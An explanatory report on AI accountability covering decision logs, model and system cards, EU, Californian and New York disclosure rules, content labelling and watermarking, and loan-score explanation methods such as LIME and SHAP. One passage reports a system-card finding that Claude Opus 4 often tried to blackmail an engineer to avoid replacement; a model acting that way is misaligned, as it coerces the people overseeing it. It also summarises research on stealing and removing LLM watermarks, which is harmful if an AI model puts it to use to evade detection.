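- A way to reproduce the random numbers. The system should derive each one from the case, the step and the number of the rerun, and from nothing else. If it simply takes the next number from a running sequence, one extra tool call changes all the numbers after it.
- The probabilities from which the language model chose its words. These make reruns easier to compare once the text has begun to differ.
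- The versions of the model, software and hardware.
- The external data the agent read, with the time it read them.
- A label for each tool that says whether it is safe to run again. An investigator can repeat a database search, but shouldn't pay out a loan a second time.

The rule for random numbers adds no burden if developers adopt it from the start, but they can't apply it to past cases. Storing the probabilities takes the most resources. The estimates are still possible without them, but less precise.

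A model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its "temperature" is set to zero, which makes it always choose the most likely word. In a 2025 test reported by Mahale, Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) and then began to differ, because the server's calculations changed slightly with the number of other requests it was handling. With software that removed this dependence, all 1,000 answers were the same.

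This is a problem for a lender that rents a language model from another company. It can't control how busy the server is, and the vendor may replace the model before anyone complains. Mahale therefore wants the log to record whether the server's calculations depend on how busy it is. He also wants the companies involved to share an identifier for the case and document who holds which part of the record, because the Act lets each company keep only the logs it controls.

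Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, published in January 2026, is more modest. It recommends managing agents' identities and limiting their access to tools and data, so that organisations can trace and control what each agent does. This would help the lender find out which agent requested the wrong credit file, but not whether that file changed the decision.

For now, a lender can make its decisions easier to trace by limiting the agent's role. The agent could collect the documents while a separate, fixed model calculates the score and a written rule applies the pass mark. An engineer could then rerun the calculation exactly and would need to check only whether the agent had supplied the right inputs.

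## What must users and the public be told about an AI system?

Logs and technical files are for authorities, auditors and courts, and someone who is refused a loan will rarely see them. The public depends on what developers publish about their systems and on the notices people get when they use an AI system.

### From datasheets to system cards

Researchers designed standard documents for AI before any law required them. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. In a datasheet, a data set's creators state why they made it, who paid for it, what it contains, and how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data. They also state whether the data are a representative sample of a larger group and how they checked, and they describe suitable uses,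 distribution and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and didn't want software to fill in the sheet, because filling it in was meant to make creators think before they collected any data.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar one- to two-page record for trained models. A model card has nine sections: basic details such as the version, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Developers should break down the results by group and by combinations of groups, because an average can hide a serious fault. Gebru and colleagues cite three commercial programs that classified people's gender from photos almost perfectly for lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

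The template was weak on training data from the start. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to describe this data in practice, and asked for only minimal information in that case. Developers have also been selective about the rest of the template. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but more than 80% had nothing on interpretability.

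Companies that sell chatbots now publish system cards. *Policy Cards* (2025) describes these as summaries of risks, safeguards and performance for a deployed system, whereas a model card describes a trained model. The difference matters because a chatbot combines a trained model with filters, tools and standing instructions, which change how it behaves.

System cards are much longer than the original two pages and can say a lot about how a model behaves in tests, but they can still leave out what went into it. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, ran to about 60 pages, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, from May 2025, to about 120. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer in an invented scenario in which the company was about to replace it. Some cards now also include findings about a model's internal workings. But OpenAI declined to disclose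 GPT-4's size, its training compute or how its training data was put together.

### What EU law makes developers disclose

Article 13 of the AI Act will require a document of this kind for high-risk systems. The provider must write instructions that enable the deployer to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. A lender that buys a credit-scoring model would learn the model's intended purpose, how accurate it is and by what measure, which foreseeable conditions make it risky, what input data it needs, how people should oversee it and how to collect its logs.

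The article is weaker on explanations. A provider has to describe the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable", so a company selling a deep network without any such ability can apparently leave this out. In credit scoring, the instructions go to the lender, not the applicant, and the duty doesn't start until 2 December 2027.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models and has applied to new ones since August 2025. The AI Office and national authorities can request detailed technical documentation from providers. Companies that build products on a model must receive enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. If they release a model under an open-source licence, they need not write the documentation for authorities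 or product builders, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

The Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a standard documentation form that specifies who may receive each item. Details of training compute and energy use, for example, go to authorities on request. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they write in the form. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the one on transparency.

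The Commission's template for the training summary, also from July 2025, requires little detail, even though the summary must be "sufficiently detailed". Providers name the large public data sets they used and describe other sources, such as licensed data, user data and text from other models. For data collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, or fewer if the company is small. They give the quantity of text in one of three bands, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A newspaper could find out that a company had copied a lot from its website, but not which articles.

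### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put the main duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. A separate California law on training data applies to developers of any size.

| Law | What the public gets | What only authorities get | Start |
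|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 53 | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, on request | August 2025 for new models |
| California, frontier developers (SB 53) | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 |
| New York, frontier developers (RAISE Act) | Safety framework | Serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
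| California, training data (AB 2013) | Summary of the data sets | Nothing extra | January 2026 |

A company can comply with California's reporting duty by including the required information in its system card, so the law partly makes an existing practice mandatory. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one of the model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law therefore doesn't require a large developer to report that its model treats one group of loan applicants worse than another.

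California's law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a problem that voluntary cards do not address. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's approach more closely. New York allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and puts a new office in the state's financial regulator in charge of supervision.

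Under the training-data law, a developer must disclose, among other things, where its data sets came from, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether it bought or licensed them. It can give their size as a general range. These disclosures are less specific than the EU's list of domains, but clearer about whether personal data was used. The AI company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

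### How much developers disclose

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues started the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 to measure what developers of large general-purpose models make public. A developer earns one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing the wages it pays to people who produce training data.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
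| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

These averages exaggerate how much companies changed. In 2023 the researchers collected information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rewrote the indicators and made several harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). It also scored xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, and xAI and Midjourney got only 14 points each.

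Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost 2 to 6 points, which the new indicators could easily explain. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, drops that are harder to explain by the new indicators alone. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that scores depend mainly on how much each company cares about transparency, because the industry faces no common pressure. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, though IBM sells mostly to other companies, which may demand such information.

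Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. They publish many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

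A more basic objection is that the Index rewards disclosure without verifying it. A company that describes poor working conditions for its data workers can earn the same point as one that describes good conditions, and a company that describes them falsely might earn it too. Gebru and colleagues had warned that a datasheet isn't proof of what a data set contains. A few indicators do cover things outsiders can check, such as whether the company releases its model's parameters, its training code or the prompts it used in tests. But each of these earns no more credit than disclosing an organisation chart. The Index is a reasonable guide to what companies are willing to put in writing, but a high score is weak evidence that their systems are safe or fair.

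### Notices at the moment of use

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the EU's rules for people who encounter AI directly. It applies to five situations:

| Situation | Who must act | Duty | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person interacts with a chatbot or agent | Provider | Design it to tell people that it is AI | It is obvious; some police uses |
| A system generates text, images, audio or video | Provider | Mark the output for software to recognise, and make detection possible | Standard editing and minor changes; some police uses |
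| A system infers emotions from faces or voices, or sorts people by such data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | Some police uses |
| A deepfake | Deployer | Label it visibly or audibly | Private use; some police uses; lighter rules for art and satire |
| AI-generated text informs the public about a matter of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI produced or altered it | Human review with editorial responsibility; private use; some police uses |

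All these duties began on 2 August 2026, except that providers of generative systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their systems' output. Unlike the high-risk rules, Article 50 has no lasting exemption for older systems. The European Commission explains how it interprets the article in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines don't bind the courts.

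A lender with a chatbot on its website needs to tell customers at the start of the conversation that they are talking to an AI. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" is too vague, and so is a general statement that services on the site use AI. A line in the terms and conditions isn't sufficient. The Commission thinks one clear notice is usually enough, but expects reminders where people could easily come to harm, as with financial advice or AI companions. The chatbot must also answer truthfully if a customer asks whether it is human.

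The Commission would exempt obvious cases only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI, such as programmers using a coding tool. General awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for, so if the lender's agent phones an employer to confirm an applicant's salary, it must say that it is an AI calling for the lender.

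None of this covers the score of 600. The guidelines exclude decision-support software that runs in the background, because the applicant never interacts with it. They also exclude an employee's use of AI to draft replies, if the employee properly reviews and sends them. An applicant could therefore get a prominent notice about the chatbot that answered a question on opening hours but, until December 2027, no notice under the AI Act about the model that led to the refusal.

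### Deepfakes and public-interest text

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly, to include realistic people who could plausibly exist. A fake video of a politician giving a speech needs a label regardless of the deployer's intentions, and so does a product photo that makes the product look better than it is. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't need one, because nobody would think it was real.

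The label must be perceptible without special tools, and people must encounter it no later than the content. The EU offers free labelling icons. According to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*, deployers must embed the icon in the content, where nothing can cover it. A film with a digitally recreated actor can use a less intrusive notice that doesn't spoil the film.

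The biggest gap is private use. Someone who makes a deepfake for personal reasons and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it under Article 50, though other laws may forbid the content. The platform that spreads the video doesn't have to label it under Article 50 either, because it isn't a deployer. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, and very large platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce the risks of deceptive content. Viewers may therefore see labels on advertisements but not on harmful clips posted anonymously.

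The exemption for text is broad enough for most serious publishers to be able to use it, or at least it should be. A newspaper can publish an AI-written summary of a council decision without a label if an editor has checked it and the publisher takes editorial responsibility. The check must at least cover the facts, so correcting the grammar isn't enough. If someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exemption no longer applies. The public can't tell whether an editor checked an unlabelled article, so enforcement will depend on authorities asking for evidence.

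### How machine-readable marks work

Because a visible label is easy to crop out, Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The Code of Practice on AI-generated content, which the Commission published in June 2026, recommends combining two methods. According to the law firm PLMJ, these are digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark.

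With signed metadata, a program that generates an image calculates the image's hash and attaches a record containing the hash, the time and the fact that AI made the image. The program signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Altering the image changes its hash, so it no longer matches the record, and any change to the record invalidates the signature. C2PA, an industry standard, works this way.

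But the note is easy to remove. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and many platforms strip metadata from uploaded pictures. CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that signatories agree to keep existing marks where feasible and to forbid their users from stripping them, but such terms won't stop a fraudster. Missing metadata therefore doesn't show that a picture is real. Valid metadata can mislead too, because a signature shows only who signed the file. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its cameras after a photographer found a way to make one model sign an image that hadn't come from it.

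A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for text. A language model gives every possible next token a score before choosing one. The watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The text still reads normally but contains more green tokens than it would by chance. A detector with the same key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens.

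If the green part is half of the vocabulary, ordinary text should contain about 50% green tokens. For a text of T tokens with G green ones, the detector calculates how far the count is above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose that the bonus raises the green share to 65%:

| Text | Green tokens | z | Chance of at least this many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unchanged | 130 | 4.2 | About 1 in 75,000 |
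| 200 tokens, half of them reworded | 115 | 2.1 | About 1 in 50 |
| 20 tokens, unchanged | 13 | 1.3 | About 1 in 8 |

The first text is almost certainly watermarked. A teacher who accused students based on the second result would wrongly accuse about one in 50 of those who wrote their own work. The third text is too short to tell whether it is watermarked. Watermarks are also weak in text that leaves the model little choice of words, such as a quotation or a list of capital cities, because a small bonus can't change the next word.

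Attackers can also forge watermarks. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, sent many queries to watermarked models and worked out enough of the hidden pattern to imitate or remove it. The attacks cost under $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. A forger could use them to make a harmful text look like the output of a particular company's model. Anyone who runs an open model can also delete the watermarking step.

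Image watermarks spread a faint pattern over the pixels. They can survive compression and resizing, but an attacker can add noise to the picture and have another AI model redraw it, which often destroys the pattern while leaving the picture looking much the same.

The guidelines require providers to make detection available to anyone who may encounter the content, since a mark that nobody can read is useless. But a public detector also lets an attacker edit a text until the mark disappears. As a backup, providers can keep a fingerprint or a log of their outputs. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a summary of an earlier draft, suggests this for text in particular. A company can then check whether a passage came from its system, but it has to store traces of what its users generated.

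By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission, and 103 of them had signed the part on marking, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Midjourney and xAI, which came last in the Transparency Index, and IBM, which came first, are not on the list. They must still comply with Article 50 but have to show it by other means. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a system without a working mark, so detection will mostly catch content whose makers weren't trying to hide that it was AI-generated.

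### China's labelling rules

Since 1 September 2025, China has required services that generate text, voices, faces or realistic scenes to add a label that people can see or hear. They must also use the file's metadata to state that the content is synthetic, identify the service provider and give a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

Chinese platforms must check uploads, which is the main difference from Article 50. If the metadata identify a file as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers. If there are no metadata but the user declares the content synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there are no metadata and no declaration, but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and unlike the EU's rules, China's have no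 general exemption for private users.

This covers the anonymous clip that Article 50 misses, and the graded labels let platforms be more honest than a plain yes or no would. But detecting AI content that carries no mark is unreliable, so platforms will sometimes label real photos as possibly AI-generated. The rules also require each file to carry a reference number and the name of the service that made it. Those details help to trace a fraud, but they could equally help the authorities to identify a critic. The EU guidelines avoid this risk by telling providers not to process information about the content's creator for marking and detection.

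### What labels do to readers

The Commission expects labels to help people make informed decisions. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and the UK to test how readers respond to labels. In the first, participants rated 16 headlines, some of them false and some generated by AI. The researchers randomly varied which headlines carried an "AI-generated" label.

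People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a human. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Readers treated the AI label as a mild warning that the headline might be untrue, so they trusted some accurate news less than they should have.

Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, got a different result with arguments. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some nothing about the author. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but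 the labels did not significantly affect how much people's views changed, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

The results may differ because a headline gives readers little to judge except its source, while an argument gives them reasons they can weigh regardless of who wrote it. If so, labels will do little to weaken the effect of the persuasive political messages that worry legislators most, and will do more to reduce trust in short factual items. Both experiments measured immediate reactions in surveys, and people who see labels every day may stop noticing them.

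In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave people different definitions of "AI-generated". The distrust came from people assuming that AI had written the whole piece without human supervision. For labelled news in the EU, that assumption will often be correct, because publishers can leave the label off text that an editor has properly checked. A publisher that labels checked articles anyway should therefore add that an editor reviewed them.

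## How do methods explain the output of a scoring model?

If the lender's model is a deep network, the lender can't tell from its parameters why the refused applicant scored 600, so it needs a post-hoc method to work out the reasons. The best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017. They address slightly different questions, so they can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

Suppose the network has learned this rule:

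score = 700 − 40D − 30M − 10T − 20DM

D is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 if not. M and T work the same way for missed payments and a short time in the job. The scorecard in the American example only added up points, but this rule also subtracts a further 20 points if an applicant has both high debt and missed payments. The refused applicant has all three problems, so the score is 700 − 40 − 30 − 10 − 20 = 600. In practice the lender would see only the scores, but here the rule is known, so we can check what each method gets right.

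### Removing one factor at a time

The simplest test is to remove one problem at a time and see how the score changes. Without the high debt, the applicant would score 660, a gain of 60. Without the missed payments, the score would be 650, a gain of 50, and with more time in the job it would be 610, a gain of 10.

These gains add up to 120, but the applicant is only 100 points below a clean record. Removing either the debt or the missed payments also removes the 20-point penalty for having both, so the test counts that penalty twice. Adding one problem at a time to a clean record gives 40, 30 and 10, a total of only 80, because the debt and the missed payments never occur together.

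The test fails completely for some models. For example, a model might deduct the same 100 points for high debt, missed payments or both. For an applicant with both problems, clearing only one would not change the score, so the test would suggest that neither mattered.

### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin avoided this by changing several factors at once. Their method, LIME, which they presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple model that imitates the opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single case. It has four steps:

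1. Create many variants of the applicant, each with some of the problems removed.
2. Get the opaque model's score for each variant.
3. Give more weight to the variants that most resemble the real applicant.
4. Fit a short linear formula to the weighted scores. The numbers in that formula are the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

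Here f is the opaque model and z is a variant. The weight π(z) shrinks as the variant gets further from the real applicant. Ω penalizes complexity and can rule out any formula with more than a chosen number of factors.

The loan example has only eight variants, including the original. Suppose the lender scores each of them once and cuts a variant's weight to a third for every problem removed. The best fit is then roughly

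score ≈ 711 − 55D − 45M − 10T

This estimates 601 for the applicant, very close to the real score. It is less accurate for someone with a clean record, estimating 711 instead of 700, but LIME is designed to be accurate only near the case it explains.

The deductions depend on how quickly the weights shrink. If all eight variants count equally, the deductions become 50, 40 and 10. If the lender gives little weight to any but the nearest variants, the deductions approach 60, 50 and 10. The method does not determine which setting is correct.

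LIME needs only the ability to query the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a 1,000-tree model on a laptop in under three seconds, using 5,000 variants of the input. Explaining a prediction of an image network took about ten minutes. If the model's output changes sharply even among variants close to the applicant, no linear formula will approximate it well. The lender can detect this by measuring how well the formula fits the variants, and it should report that fit along with the explanation.

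The method can also expose a model's faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on test data. The method showed that the program relied partly on the word "Posting", which comes from the message headers. The program had learned a quirk of the training data, where 99% of the posts containing that word were about atheism.

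### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's deductions of 55, 45 and 10 add up to 110, but the applicant's shortfall is 100 points. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP, which fixes this with a rule from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. SHAP uses it to divide the shortfall among the applicant's factors.

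To calculate the shares, start with a clean record and add the three problems one after another, noting how much the score falls each time. The order matters because whichever of debt and missed payments comes second also triggers the 20-point penalty. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders:

| Order of adding | Debt | Missed payments | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
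| Debt, missed payments, job | −40 | −50 | −10 |
| Debt, job, missed payments | −40 | −50 | −10 |
| Job, debt, missed payments | −40 | −50 | −10 |
| Missed payments, debt, job | −60 | −30 | −10 |
| Missed payments, job, debt | −60 | −30 | −10 |
| Job, missed payments, debt | −60 | −30 | −10 |
| Average | −50 | −40 | −10 |

The averages add up to exactly −100. In effect, debt and missed payments each take half of the penalty for the combination.

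The general formula for factor i, with n factors in total, is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is the set of factors that come before i, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the score when only those factors are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The effect of debt is −40 when S excludes missed payments and −60 when S includes them, and each case has half the total weight.

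Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only shares of this additive kind with three properties:

- The shares add up to the difference between the starting score and the applicant's score.
- A factor that is absent gets no share.
- If the model changes so that a factor contributes more, or just as much, in every combination, its share doesn't fall.

These demands are reasonable, but they lead to a single answer only after someone has decided what it means for a factor to be absent. In the calculation above, it means that the applicant has no problem with that factor. Lundberg and Lee take it to mean that the factor is unknown, so SHAP starts from the average score of all applicants and fills in unknown factors from the data. For a scorecard that only adds points, this gives the same result as comparing the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, which is one of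 the two methods the CFPB accepts.

Filling in unknown factors is harder when factors tend to occur together. Suppose the model ignores postcodes, but everyone in one postcode has high debt. If the lender averages only over people who share the applicant's known details, learning the postcode lowers the expected score, so the explanation attributes part of the low score to the postcode although the model never uses it. If the lender instead fills in each unknown factor independently, the explanation correctly attributes nothing to the postcode. But this can produce unrealistic people, such as a 20-year-old who has spent 30 years in the same job, and the model may score them strangely because its training data included no one like them. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the first way and mostly estimated it in the second. The two agree only if the factors are independent, as Sarpong and Commey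 point out in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

Exact Shapley values are expensive to calculate because each extra factor doubles the number of combinations. Three factors have 8 combinations and 20 have more than a million, which Sarpong and Commey treat as roughly the practical limit. There are two common ways around this:

- KernelSHAP scores a sample of the combinations and fits a linear formula to them, as LIME does, but with weights that lead to Shapley values. It works on any model the lender can query. In the loan example, it gives equal weight to the six combinations between the clean record and the real applicant, forces the formula to match the score at both ends, and arrives at −50, −40 and −10.
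- TreeSHAP calculates exact values for models made of decision trees, but needs access to the trees. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. For 1,000 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, that is on the order of 800,000 steps, however many factors the lender uses.

### Integrated gradients for neural networks

Dividing the shortfall takes less computation when the model is a neural network, because software can calculate the network's gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. Tools for this are already available because training a network depends on gradients.

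The gradient at the applicant's own position isn't enough. If debt above €20,000 costs no further points, an applicant who owes €50,000 has a gradient of zero for debt, even though debt cost them a lot. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, solves this with integrated gradients. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a clean record, to the real applicant x:

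IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

To apply this to the loan, let each factor take any value between 0 and 1, so that 0.5 means moderately high debt. On the path from the clean record to the applicant, all three factors rise together from 0 to 1. When they reach a value α, the gradient for debt is −40 − 20α, which averages −50 over the path. The gradient for missed payments is −30 − 20α, which averages −40, and the gradient for the job is always −10.

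These are the Shapley values again, but the two methods don't always agree. Suppose a bank limits a mortgage to the lower of two amounts: €100,000, which the customer's income supports, and €300,000, which the house supports. If both amounts start at zero, integrated gradients attribute the whole €100,000 limit to income, because income is the lower amount all along the path. Shapley values credit income and the house with €50,000 each, because the limit would be zero if either amount were zero. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss an example of this form and admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

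Integrated gradients require access to the network's gradients, so they don't work on a vendor's model that only returns scores. They also don't suit decision trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps. Their advantage is speed. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 gradient calculations, even for images with thousands of pixels, though a translation network took up to 1,000. They recommend checking that the shares add up to the total difference and using more steps if they don't. With 20 steps, the shares in the loan example are −50.5, −40.5 and −10, and their total is 1% too large.

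### The choice of baseline

So far the applicant has been compared with someone who has a clean record and scores 700. If most of the lender's customers have high debt and no other problem, the lender might instead choose such a customer, who scores 660, as its baseline. The applicant scores 60 points below this baseline. Missed payments get −50, the short time in the job gets −10, and debt gets no share because both people have it. The main reason for the low score is now missed payments instead of debt.

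| Method | Debt | Missed payments | Short time in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one factor at a time | 60 | 50 | 10 | 120 |
| LIME, with the weights chosen above | 55 | 45 | 10 | 110 |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients, compared with a clean record | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Shapley values or integrated gradients, compared with a high-debt customer | 0 | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect in a model that multiplies two inputs, and conclude that every method of this kind depends on assumptions. They want anyone who publishes such an explanation to state the baseline and the other choices behind it.

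That is good advice for lenders too, because the choice of baseline is open to abuse. A factor gets no share if the applicant and the baseline have it in common. A lender that wanted to hide how heavily its model penalises some job could compare every applicant in that job with others in the same job, and the job would not appear in the list of reasons.

### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant can't tell from a list of shares what would have led to an approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell addressed this question in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000.

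To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real one but gets the desired score y′. It minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part pulls the score towards the target and the second keeps the changes small. The program increases λ until the score is close enough to the target.

The results depend on how the program measures the distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each factor by how much that factor typically varies between people, then adding up the results. If debts typically differ from the median by €5,000 and incomes by €10,000, paying off €5,000 counts as much as earning €10,000 more. With this measure, the program also tends to change a few factors a lot rather than many slightly, which shortens the explanation.

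They tested this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, entrance test score and race. With an ordinary squared distance, the program calculated that one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed 8.4. With the measure described above, it left previous grades unchanged. It changed only the test score for white students, but for Black students it also changed their race to white, which revealed that the network's predictions depended on race. Race may still have affected a prediction even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

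In the loan example, a search for a single change that leads to approval finds two:

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No high debt | 660 | Approved |
| No missed payments | 650 | Approved |
| Longer time in the job | 610 | Refused |

The applicant can pay off debt but can't undo past missed payments, so the first statement is better advice. The second is more useful to someone who wants to contest the payment record. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals and considering what they can change.

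Shapley values can't replace this table. A second model, with the rule 700 − 50D − 40M − 10T, gives the applicant the same score of 600 and the same Shapley values as the first. But in the second model, clearing the missed payments raises the score only to 640, which is still a refusal. An applicant who knew only the Shapley values couldn't tell which model the lender used, or whether correcting the payment record would get them the loan.

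With three factors, the lender only needs to try seven possible changes, which it can do with any model it can query. Wachter and colleagues used gradients to speed up the search for their networks. They repeated it from several random starting points because a single search can stop at a change that isn't the smallest.

The method also treats the factors as independent, which can make its advice unrealistic. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job to clear their debts will have spent less time in their current job. The advice applies only to the current model, so an applicant may spend a year paying off debt and then find that the lender has replaced the model.

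### Rudin's case for interpretable models

All these methods are used to explain a model that nobody can read. Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people shouldn't use such models for important decisions, and should use inherently interpretable ones instead, such as a short list of rules or a scorecard. The loan rule is a model of this kind. If the lender used it openly, the lender could show the applicant all four deductions, including the 20 points for the combination, without choosing a baseline.

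Her main objection is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and those people can't tell.

An explanation can predict a model's output correctly but misdescribe how the model produces it. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. The simple model would then imitate the scores quite well while misrepresenting how COMPAS calculates them.

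Complicated models are also easy to misuse. COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

The usual defence of opaque models is that they are more accurate. DARPA illustrated this supposed tension with a chart in its 2016 call for proposals, and Rudin points out that the chart wasn't based on any data. She gives three examples from her own field of tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or debt:

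- A three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.
- In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to predict credit defaults with an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well. Her team entered one and won a prize.
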